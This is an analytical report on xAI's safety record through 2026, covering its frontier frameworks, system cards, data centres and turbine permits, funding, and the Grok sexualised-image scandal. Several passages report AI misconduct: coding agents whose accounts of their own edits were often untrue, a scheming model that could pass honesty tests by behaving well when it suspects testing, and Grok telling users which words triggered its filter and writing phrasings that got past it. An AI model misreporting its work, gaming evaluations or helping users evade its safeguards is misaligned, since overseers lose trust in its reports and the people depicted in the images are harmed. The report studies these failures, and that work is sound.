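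The framework keeps the draft's exception for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risk. xAI can cite this in its defence, but the exception is so broad that the limit is closer to a guideline than a rule.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made a more basic objection there, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and does people great harm. He called the 50% threshold "comically bad" and thought the framework would reduce risk very little. He also questioned the excuse for Grok Code Fast 1, asking what analysis of loss of control would exempt a coding agent. When he republished the piece about two weeks after the framework came out, xAI had not replied, and he had heard no disagreement from anyone else.

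He is right that the test is a poor measure of the danger. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is obeying them, and may have no aims of its own. A scheming model could pass by being truthful whenever it suspects a test. Still, people who supervise an AI system depend on what it tells them, so honesty matters somewhat for control. A numerical limit, even a lenient one, also lets outsiders notice when a company exceeds it, as Stein-Perlman noticed within weeks.

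His point about coding agents has held up. These agents edit files and run commands, often without anyone watching, and then report what they did. By July 2026 xAI had an internal test that compares an agent's report with the state of its files. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.5 scored 84%, so about one report in six was not fully true. Opus 4.8 scored 59% on the same test, and nobody outside xAI has checked the test.

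Meanwhile, xAI changed how it used the MASK benchmark. For Grok 4.20, it reported 27% on a "modified version" without describing the changes. It compared this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as in the original card, so the improvement may partly reflect a different test. For Grok 4.5, it stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, and the rate fell to 0.67%. Excluding these answers is sensible, because playing a role isn't lying. But without a score for an older Grok under the new grading, or for Grok 4.5 under the old one, the fall from 49% is little evidence of greater honesty. SpaceXAI also describes the result as a release indicator and not a pass/fail test, which means the old limit no longer applied.

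### How the framework changed, and what the law requires

The framework of August 2025 improved on the draft. It applied to models already on sale, and its two limits were commitments, whereas the draft had given only examples. It also listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as obtaining restricted supplies, for which Grok must not give detailed help. xAI had worked these out with SecureBio, RAND and other expert bodies. But xAI dropped the draft's thresholds for virology and hacking benchmarks, and promised to add new ones later.

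xAI updated the document on 30 December 2025 as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it declares to be in compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Both numerical limits stayed, and so did the promise of more. xAI adopted the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The earlier version had started at 100 deaths. The new version also made named "risk owners" responsible for regular audits and added a review of risks from xAI's own internal use of its models.

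The California act took effect on 1 January 2026 and made part of the old custom a legal duty. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Grok 4.20 card, xAI's first of 2026, adds supported languages, types of output, intended uses and a contact address, all of which the act requires.

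The act makes the six-day gap for Grok 4.5 more serious than it would have been a year earlier. If the card was the only report xAI published for that model, it came too late under the act. But the required information does not have to be in a document called a system card, so xAI may have posted it elsewhere on its website by 8 July.

In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for developers, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. Developers who follow the code's safety chapter assess severe risks before releasing a model and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so a company can follow the code closely and still tell the public little.

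xAI rewrote its framework around the code's terms in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5. The new version covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is firmer about procedure. Evaluations are now "a precondition for release", xAI must make a full assessment at least once a year, and the clause about benefits outweighing risks is gone. xAI also revised its view of hacking. In December it had relied on tests that placed its models below a human professional, while in June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

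However, the new framework contains no numerical limits. It drops MASK and the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions. xAI refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without stating any of them, and will proceed if it finds the risks "acceptable". It may share the details with regulators, who could then hold the company to them. Other readers could compare Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9% with the old limit, but they have nothing to compare the next model's results with. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI also calls the model's knowledge of biology "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

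The new version also omits the passage listing what xAI "may publish". In it, xAI promises only to document its assessments, although the California act still requires the company to publish a report.

### How outsiders rated xAI

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how much they disclose. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero on the first question, which is about how the company acquires its training data. That is slightly harsh, because the Grok 4 card does mention public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. But the card covers all of this in one sentence, with almost no detail about what is in the data or how xAI obtained it.

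Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok itself. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, rates Grok's overall risk as "Unacceptable" and cites safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation. The testers used the website, the @grok account on X and the mobile app, which Apple's store rated as suitable from age 13.

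This does not contradict the low rates of refusal failure in xAI's cards, which mostly come from sending prepared requests to a model. These tests do not cover age checks or the moderation of public posts. In its frameworks of August and December 2025, xAI had presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure because the public could scrutinise its answers and staff could respond quickly. Common Sense Media tested Grok's X account and listed its moderation among the failures.

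## 2024 to January 2026: data centres and investment while documents were missing

Between the spring of 2024 and January 2026, xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres, opened a second, and raised more than $40 billion in equity and debt. In the same period it launched Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4 without safety reports. The order of events gives little support to the idea that skipping such reports helps a company build faster or attract more money. xAI did clearly speed up its construction with a different shortcut, which involved air pollution permits.

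### How xAI built Colossus so quickly

xAI's first data centre, Colossus, stands in Memphis, Tennessee, in a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an estimate based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By 2 September the building had 100,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip for training large models, drawing about 139 megawatts.

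xAI says the job took 122 days. Epoch AI's two dates are 131 days apart, which is close enough to make the claim credible. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company writes that it had been told to expect 24 months. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that xAI's later owner filed for its stock-market listing, makes a similar comparison, with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. But that benchmark is for construction on empty land, while xAI had moved into an existing shell.

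Installation was also quick. NVIDIA (2024) reports that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Thousands of chips in the cluster work on one model and constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. NVIDIA says its networking equipment achieved 95% data throughput in Colossus, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet, though this is a supplier's claim about its own product. NVIDIA also describes itself as a joint builder of the cluster, and such close help from the maker of the chips was probably very valuable.

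By late October 2024, according to the same announcement, xAI was doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips. xAI says the doubling took 92 days, after 122 days for the initial build. Those figures add up to 214 days, but xAI's own timeline gives 276 from groundbreaking to full size, so neither figure covers about two months of the work. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus reached 200,000 chips by 17 February 2025, the day xAI launched Grok 3. A quarter of the chips were H200s, a newer model. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at that point at $10.5 billion and its power at 278 megawatts.

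Colossus was the largest AI data centre in the world until June 2025, having held that position since September 2024. According to Epoch AI, it was then overtaken by a site in New Carlisle with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Amazon built the site for Anthropic, which publishes long system cards.

### The gas turbines

The local grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus in time. According to Cleanview, which tracks data centres and their power supplies, mobile generators arrived on site about four months before xAI switched Colossus on. By May 2025 xAI was getting 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked for another 150.

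The grid connection could not power the full cluster. Epoch AI estimates that each chip needed about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network but not cooling, so the grid alone could have run about 108,000 chips. Nearly half of Colossus depended on power that xAI generated itself.

xAI generated it with gas turbines, for which it had no permits. E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports that the company operated as many as 35 of them, starting in June 2024, and applied for permits only about six months later. None had pollution controls to limit emissions that cause smog. Together they could produce up to 421 megawatts, according to De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.

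On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 permanent turbines. The local newspaper Tri-State Defender reports that the department required equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and stated that xAI met all applicable environmental rules. xAI promised that the plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to the television station WREG.

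Opponents wanted the county to shut the turbines down and fine xAI for the previous year. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a non-profit law firm, pointed out that the Memphis area already fails national smog standards and that parts of South Memphis have cancer risks four times the national average. Two weeks later it appealed against the permit on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) and a local group. One of the law center's lawyers argues in E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* that the decision would encourage any company to install turbines before asking for permission.

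How much harm the turbines did is less clear. WREG reports that a study for the city found no elevated pollution near the site, but the law centre objected that the study had not measured ozone. That omission is serious because ozone is the main ingredient of smog, which was the chief complaint. However, the critics' figures on asthma and cancer describe South Memphis before xAI arrived, so they don't show how much the turbines added.

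Starting the turbines without a permit probably saved xAI months at a time when it needed the cluster to train Grok 3. The county took roughly half a year to decide on the permit. If xAI had applied when construction began in April 2024 and the review had taken as long, it would have had permission around October, four months after it actually started the turbines. The wait might have been shorter if the application had caused no controversy, or longer if the county had first demanded the pollution controls. By comparison, launching Grok 4 before its safeguards were ready saved xAI six weeks at most.

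### Colossus 2

xAI began a second data centre in Memphis within days of launching Grok 3. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers were clearing land beside an existing building by 28 February 2025. By 19 October the first cluster was probably running, with 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors. Epoch AI rates it as equal to 278,000 H100s and estimates its power at 239 megawatts and its cost at $9.1 billion.

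SpaceX claims that xAI brought this cluster online in 91 days. Epoch AI's dates are 233 days apart, so the 91 days can cover only the last part of the work. The build was still fast, but SpaceX's conclusion that xAI was speeding up depends on comparing the 91 days at Colossus 2 with the 122 at Colossus, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The turbine dispute continued at Colossus 2. xAI put the turbines for it just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have done so to get approval faster. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* describes the later lawsuit, which alleges that xAI was running 27 turbines there without an air permit, near homes, schools and churches. According to Gizmodo, the period in question is August to December 2025, which includes the weeks when the first cluster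 started up. Mississippi did not allow xAI to build a plant with 41 turbines until March 2026. The Decoder writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency had by then found xAI's turbines in violation of federal law. The lawsuit was still going on in May 2026.

xAI exaggerated the size of its data centres. In January 2026 it said it had ended the previous year with the equivalent of more than one million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites that month add up to about 554,000. Part of the gap could be chips that xAI rented elsewhere, or had received but not yet switched on. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports a similar gap for the second site alone: Musk announced that it had reached one gigawatt, while satellite images showed enough cooling for 350 megawatts.

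### The funding rounds

SpaceX's prospectus lists the price investors paid per xAI share in each funding round. The share price is a better measure of success than the valuation, because new money and the merger with X both raised the valuation without making existing shares worth more.

| Date | Deal | New money | Price per share | xAI's valuation | Nearest safety lapse | OpenAI; Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
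| May 2024 | Series B | $7.0bn | $11.97 | about $24bn | none; xAI had just signed the Seoul commitments | over $80bn; about $18bn |
| December 2024 | Series C | $6.0bn | $21.65 | about $50bn | Grok 2 launched without published safety tests | $157bn; about $18bn |
| 28 March 2025 | Merger with X | none | – | $80bn, plus $33bn for X | Grok 3 launched without a system card | $157bn; $61.5bn |
| About 1 July 2025 | Loans and Series D | $5bn debt, $5bn equity | $36.56 | not announced | missed deadline for the safety framework | $300bn; $61.5bn |
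| 6 January 2026 | Series E | $20bn | $75.46 | about $230bn | two models over xAI's own limit on dishonesty | $500bn; $183bn |

The sums for 2024 come from the prospectus, the split between debt and equity in July 2025 from De Chant, and the $230 billion valuation from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The other valuations are those the companies announced or the press reported at the time. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table gives the last completed round or share sale before each date.

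The March 2025 merger with X deserves the least weight, because Musk controlled both companies and announced both prices himself, and the companies exchanged shares without raising any cash. The merger gave xAI direct control of X's posts and users. It also added X's debts and most of the combined company's revenue.

Some of the equity in the July deal also came from SpaceX, which Musk ran. The prospectus shows that SpaceX held about 55 million of the 175 million Series D shares, worth $2 billion of the $6.4 billion total at the round's price. That total is higher than the $5 billion reported in July, perhaps because xAI sold more shares later. Outsiders therefore set the price for about two-thirds of the round, and SpaceX accepted the same price for the rest.

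Series E is the best evidence that independent investors valued xAI highly. xAI aimed to raise $15 billion and raised $20 billion, from investors including Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority (xAI, 2026). They paid 3.5 times as much per share as investors had in December 2024. Silberling (2026) noted in *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding* that xAI had not disclosed whether the money was equity or debt. The prospectus shows that xAI had sold $13.5 billion of Series E shares by 31 December 2025. At least two-thirds of the money was therefore equity, and that portion arrived before January, when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was at its height.

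Those investors were paying almost entirely for expected growth. They valued xAI at about 460 times its annualized revenue, which Sacra estimates was about $500 million at the end of 2025, excluding advertising on X. SpaceX reports that its AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, which lowers the multiple to about 72. That business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

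### What investors and lenders said they were buying

In its Series E announcement, xAI listed its data centres first among the things investors were paying for, followed by the Grok 4 models, voice and image products, and the 600 million people who used X or Grok each month. xAI said it would spend the money on more infrastructure, new products and research. It did not mention safety tests, its safety framework or system cards, although it had published several system cards by then.

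DFJ Growth, an investment firm, added little in its short post *xAI Raises $20B Series E*, which repeats xAI's list of uses and quotes Musk thanking investors for their "faith in our company". xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to a reporter's request for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026).

Public statements like these are weak evidence of what investors care about. Companies write them to advertise, and a large investor can ask for test results in private. An investor worried about safety would more likely have stayed away quietly than issued a press release. Still, too few stayed away to prevent xAI from raising a third more than its target.

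Nvidia's investment is even weaker evidence about safety. Nvidia supplies most of xAI's chips, so some of the money it invested was likely to come back as orders. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of Cisco, which makes networking equipment.

The lenders had different reasons for caution. SpaceX lists among its debts a set of xAI notes at 12.5% interest, secured on company assets. That rate is high for a secured loan, which suggests that lenders saw a real chance that xAI would be unable to pay. xAI spent $12.7 billion on data centres and equipment in a year, with $3.2 billion in revenue, which would worry a lender. Nothing in the prospectus connects the rate to Grok's behaviour or to missing reports. SpaceX also mentions financing arrangements for the chips. If such a loan is backed by chips, the lender's main protection is their resale value, which doesn't depend on whether Grok has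 a system card.

These sums also make it unlikely that xAI paid for its data centres by saving on safety. If thorough testing and reporting had required 100 more employees at $1 million a year each, the cost would have been $100 million, less than 1% of what xAI's business spent on data centres and equipment in 2025. Any gain from skipping that work would have been in time rather than money.

In its prospectus of May 2026, xAI's owner warned investors that the EU's AI Act and the new laws on frontier AI in California and New York could be a risk to the business, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). A missing report can now bring a penalty, so investors have a financial reason to ask about it. They had much less reason in 2024 and 2025, when the only commitments were voluntary.

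### The Pentagon contract

On 14 July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Grok had praised Hitler six days earlier, and xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card five days earlier. E&E News noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the turbine permit. xAI's critics found it striking that the company could still win government business after such a week.

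The department also announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic and Google on the same day, and had given one to OpenAI in June. All three had a better record than xAI of publishing safety information. The department must have prepared the awards well before the antisemitic posts, so the timing doesn't suggest that it was indifferent to them, but neither the posts nor the missing card seems to have been enough to make it cancel or postpone the announcement.

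In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question the choice of xAI for the contract. She raised Grok's antisemitic posts and false answers, and asked whether Musk had benefited improperly from his recent work for the government. Musk's government connections are a possible explanation for the contract that is unrelated to safety reports. He had been one of the president's closest allies until shortly before the award, although the two fell out publicly in June.

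The contract was also small for a company of xAI's size. The $200 million was a maximum, and even the full amount would have covered less than a week of the AI business's 2025 spending on data centres and equipment. The contract's main value to xAI was as a reference for other government customers. SpaceX's prospectus describes existing government relationships as an advantage in selling AI, but those relationships include many years of rocket launches.

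### What xAI already had before Grok 3

Before xAI launched Grok 3 without a system card, it had found a building for Colossus and installed the turbines and about 200,000 chips. It had also raised almost $14 billion in equity, more than the $10.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates the cluster had cost. Since the construction and fundraising came first, the missing card can't have caused them.

The December 2024 investment suggests at most that investors didn't mind xAI's lack of safety reports, not that the lack helped xAI raise money. Investors could have known about the practice, since xAI had released Grok 2 without publishing safety tests, before it did the same with Grok 3. But the Grok 2 omission had attracted little attention, and xAI was not yet claiming to have the world's best model. It is also unclear why investors would have paid more because a report was missing.

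The later money came after the lapses, so the order of events doesn't rule out that the lapses helped xAI raise it. The most plausible link is indirect. If skipping safety work let xAI launch Grok 4 sooner, and the model's high scores impressed investors, then the omission helped to raise money. The dates limit how large this effect could have been. xAI had agreed the July deal before Grok 4 came out, and the model was six months old when xAI announced Series E. If xAI had held Grok 4 back for six weeks until its system card was ready, investors would still have had more than four months to judge it, and the same data centres to assess.

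xAI's rivals also grew at a similar pace. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $500 billion in the year to October 2025, a factor of 3.2, and Anthropic's tripled between March and September. xAI's share price rose by a factor of 3.5 between the rounds of December 2024 and January 2026. The comparison is rough, because the rivals' valuations include new money and the periods differ. Still, investors were paying far more for all three companies, including the two that regularly published system cards, and a boom in the whole industry explains most of xAI's rise without any reference to its safety record. Three companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect in either direction.

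xAI's fast construction and its missing safety reports may also have a common cause. xAI says it built Colossus so fast because it "questioned everything" and removed whatever was unnecessary. SpaceX describes a similar method, "The Algorithm", which is to make the requirements less dumb, delete steps, and only then optimise what remains. A company with that habit may well treat an air permit and a safety report as two more steps to delete. Investors who wanted the speed would then have accepted the missing reports too, even if the reports would have taken almost no time.

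## January to December 2026: sexualised images, departing staff and investigations

From 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, Grok posted an estimated three million sexualised images on X. Many were altered photographs of real women, and some appeared to show children. xAI announced its $20 billion Series E round during this period, on 6 January. Over the following months, regulators opened investigations and half of xAI's founders left. Two American states sued in November. At last report, neither the British regulator nor the European Commission had announced a finding or a fine over the images.

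### The editing feature and its missing limits

xAI had allowed sexual content for months before that. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode", which TechSpot (2026) describes as designed to produce material unsuitable for work. In December it let all users generate and edit images, according to Virginia's lawsuit, which OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) summarises. Then, on 29 December, X began offering its users a way to alter real photos, as Newswav reports. A request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough. Everyone on X could see the result, including the woman in the picture. On 1 January Musk had Grok put him in a bikini too.

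Virginia argues that most major developers avoid the problem by refusing to make sexualised images at all. xAI had chosen to allow them, so it needed another way to protect people who had not agreed to appear in them, such as a rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photo. X announced such a rule only in mid-January. According to Virginia, xAI also told Grok in its published system prompt to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. That is a poor default for a service that also edits strangers' photographs, even if it may be true in a story about adults.

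xAI knew about the risk to children, because its Grok 4 card of August 2025 had described filters against requests for child sexual abuse material. It also could not blame stray code, as it had when Grok praised Hitler. For the bikini pictures at least, Grok simply did what users asked and the feature allowed.

### How many images there were

The figure of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly in those eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images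 gives about three million. The sample contained 101 images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

With a sample this large, the 65% has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassification is a larger source of error, since software can misjudge a person's age or label an ordinary swimsuit as sexual. The images also don't show whether the people in them consented, so the three million figure is not a count of victims.

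The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. Most of the difference is because the newspaper counted only images of women. CCDH's own figure for women, over two more days, was almost two million, so the two estimates support each other fairly well.

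Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. CCDH's average works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative. It examined a stream of images on a single early day and tried to count only the nonconsensual ones. None of these figures includes images that people made privately in the separate Grok app. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

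Musk wrote in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement was narrower than the accusation, because CCDH counted sexualised images, which can include images of children wearing bikinis.

### What X changed

X first answered that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it restricted image editing to paying subscribers, who could still use Grok to undress people in images (Futurism, 2026). Five days later X added technical limits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the @grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country, and that X would block users from generating new images of real people in bikinis wherever such images were illegal.

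X took 16 days to introduce a worldwide restriction on a feature it had just launched. It seems the engineers could have done the same work before 29 December, though they may have worked unusually fast under pressure.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that, despite the restriction on X, the standalone app was apparently still undressing people after 14 January. Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Virginia's investigators tried Grok with a test account shortly before the state sued in November. According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), they say that when Grok blocked a request, it explained which words had triggered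 the filter and wrote alternatives that worked. If so, the safeguards were still poor eleven months after the scandal began.

### Investigations and lawsuits

| Authority or plaintiff | Step taken | Latest reported state | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Investigation of X, 12 January | Evidence gathered, no provisional finding (14 October) | Possible fine of 10% of revenue or £18m, whichever is higher |
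| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation of X and xAI, 3 February | Opened; no outcome known | None known |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, 26 January | Undecided (3 December) | No fine over Grok |
| California's attorney general | Investigation of xAI and Grok | Opened; no finding known | None known |
| Virginia's attorney general | Lawsuit, 23 November | No hearing date at filing | Up to $2,500 per wilful violation, up to $1,000 per violation in costs, plus restitution and profits |
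| Oregon's attorney general | Lawsuit, 23 November | Just filed | Not stated |
| City of Baltimore | Lawsuit under its consumer protection law | No outcome known | Not stated |
| Private plaintiffs | Lawsuits over training data and missing safeguards | Allegations only | Not stated |

Ofcom is investigating X rather than xAI because of a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web and cannot make pornography. Even where the act applies to a chatbot, it generally does not cover images it makes for one person. Grok's images on X reached other users, so X had to assess the risk and remove illegal material. By its update of 14 October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had complied. If it finds grounds to think X did not, it must issue a provisional decision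 and let X respond before making a final one.

Ofcom has already obtained some changes without making any finding. X closed a gap that had let users see pornography without an age check, and xAI stopped British users from making or viewing pornographic images in standalone Grok. It also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with people in Britain.

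The European case is more relevant to system cards. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into, among other things, whether X sent regulators a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. Such a report would serve much of the same purpose for a new feature on X as a system card does for a new model, except that the law requires it and X would send it to the Commission.

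In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) read the three annual risk reports that X produced under that law. X did not assess Grok in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. X might answer that Grok is a separate service that it did not have to assess. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

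The European fine that X received in December 2025 came from an older case rather than from the image scandal. That case concerned transparency, including X's public database of advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

In their November lawsuits, Virginia and Oregon claim that Musk's companies deceived users by promising protection they did not provide. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also says that xAI removed safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The state alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on the image generator while xAI was behind its rivals. Before suing, Virginia offered the companies a voluntary settlement, which they declined to sign.

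xAI answered that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. It said it acts against such users' accounts and notifies the police, and earlier in 2026 it had sued one of its own users for making sexual images of real people. This is a reasonable answer about people who worked hard to get around the filters. It doesn't explain why the feature put strangers in bikinis on a plain request.

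Vergnolle mentions that one of the private lawsuits accuses the company of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. This allegation, so far unproven, is far more serious than a failure to filter. She also cites a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That suspicion is also unproven, and it would be an unusual motive for a safety failure.

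### What former staff said about the safety team

For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post in February 2026. Vergnolle and Virginia's complaint repeat the number, but the three sources are not independent confirmations. Both states relied heavily on press investigations.

According to HuffPost Greece's summary of the Post article, the former xAI employees also said Musk spent more time at the company after leaving government and pressed for new measures of success, such as the number of seconds people actively used Grok. xAI then loosened its filters for sexual content and launched sexualised characters, despite staff warnings about the legal and ethical risks. It asked workers who prepared training data to sign a document accepting exposure to violent and sexual material. After the outcry over the images,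 the company announced stronger safety measures.

One of two other former employees who spoke to The Verge said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that, according to this source, Musk deliberately made the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since xAI had published several system cards by then and the person who tested Grok 4 in July 2025 had spoken to a member of its safety staff. But the remark fits the Post's account of a very small team. A staff shortage might also explain why the Grok 4 card was late and why later cards needed so many corrections, though nobody has shown who wrote them.

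The most detailed accusation comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model responds to users. In June 2026 he sued in a California court, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim says he warned company leaders about discriminatory behaviour and about Grok giving out information on weapons of mass destruction (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his findings to them. xAI had published the Grok 4 card about a month earlier.

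Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. He accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against people who wanted them. xAI and SpaceX had not publicly responded when Mullick wrote. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation of Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI. Kim's account deserves attention because he worked on the product, but he is seeking damages, and a court has yet to hear the company's side.

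### Musk's defence

Musk has reportedly replied to such criticism that safety is everyone's job and that separate safety departments exist to reassure outsiders. The argument has some merit, because a safety department that cannot stop a launch may be of little use. Google and OpenAI both have safety teams, yet they released models without timely system cards in 2025. The engineers who build a feature are also often the first to see how people might abuse it.

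Virginia says xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases between September and December 2025. Police initially could not use more than 90% of them, because xAI left out basic information about the user and location until the clearing house intervened. If that is accurate, xAI was detecting a great deal of suspected abuse but wasting most of that effort by submitting incomplete forms. Some safety work has to be a particular person's job, and making someone responsible for checking the forms would fix this problem.

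Shared responsibility also fails if nobody can block a decision. In February 2025, one employee could reportedly change Grok's prompt without asking a colleague. The Post reports that employees raised objections in the months before the image scandal, and xAI went ahead anyway. Kim's case would be an even more direct test. He was on the post-training team and treated safety as part of his job, as Musk's principle requires, and he says the company fired him for it.

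xAI's written policy does not follow the principle either, because its framework of 30 December 2025 gave risks named owners.

### Why founders and engineers left

In February 2026, in the week after SpaceX announced it was buying xAI, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving, according to Liberal.gr, which summarises reports by TechCrunch and The Verge. By then, half of the company's founders had left.

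Musk said that some departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", which required the company to part with people. Some of those who left said they wanted to start something new, and several used money from the SpaceX deal to do so. The two former employees who spoke to The Verge described growing disappointment with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. But at least one of them had left before the February departures, so the people who left later may have had different reasons.

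They also complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had produced nothing fundamentally new compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Their view is some evidence against the idea that a company gets ahead by neglecting safety, since they thought xAI was doing so and was still behind. Virginia's allegation suggests that xAI may have loosened its limits because it was behind and wanted users. Permissive image tools could have brought in users without helping xAI build a better model, so both accounts could be true.

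### What the scandal cost, and what it earned

The clearest financial effect on record is a rise in X's revenue. Purchases in its mobile app brought in 18% more in a single day when X restricted image editing to subscribers in January, according to Virginia's complaint. The state presents this as profit from abuse. One day's rise is weak evidence, though, because the percentage comes without a dollar figure and some people may have subscribed for harmless edits. The Post also reported that use of Grok had grown, but many things could have contributed, including the publicity.

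Potential penalties range from trivial to serious. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue. For X alone that would be less than $320 million, a tenth of the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. That business spent as much on data centres and equipment about every nine days. A fine based on the whole SpaceX group's revenue would be larger. In Virginia, the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 each, 10,000 violations would cost $25 million. If the court counted each of the 986,624 downloads of the Grok app to devices in the state, the total would be about $2.5 billion, though nothing yet suggests it would count that way.

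xAI did lose access to some customers. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and free users lost the editing feature on X. Press coverage of the November lawsuits names no business customer that left over the images. Nor does the Series E round show that investors didn't mind, because most of that money had arrived before the outcry.

The loss of half its founders may have been the greatest harm to xAI in 2026, but at most part of that loss resulted from releasing Grok without system cards. People also left to start companies, because Musk reorganised xAI, or because they thought Grok was not catching up. No one has published a count of departures by reason.

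## September 2025 to December 2026: how later Grok models compared with their rivals

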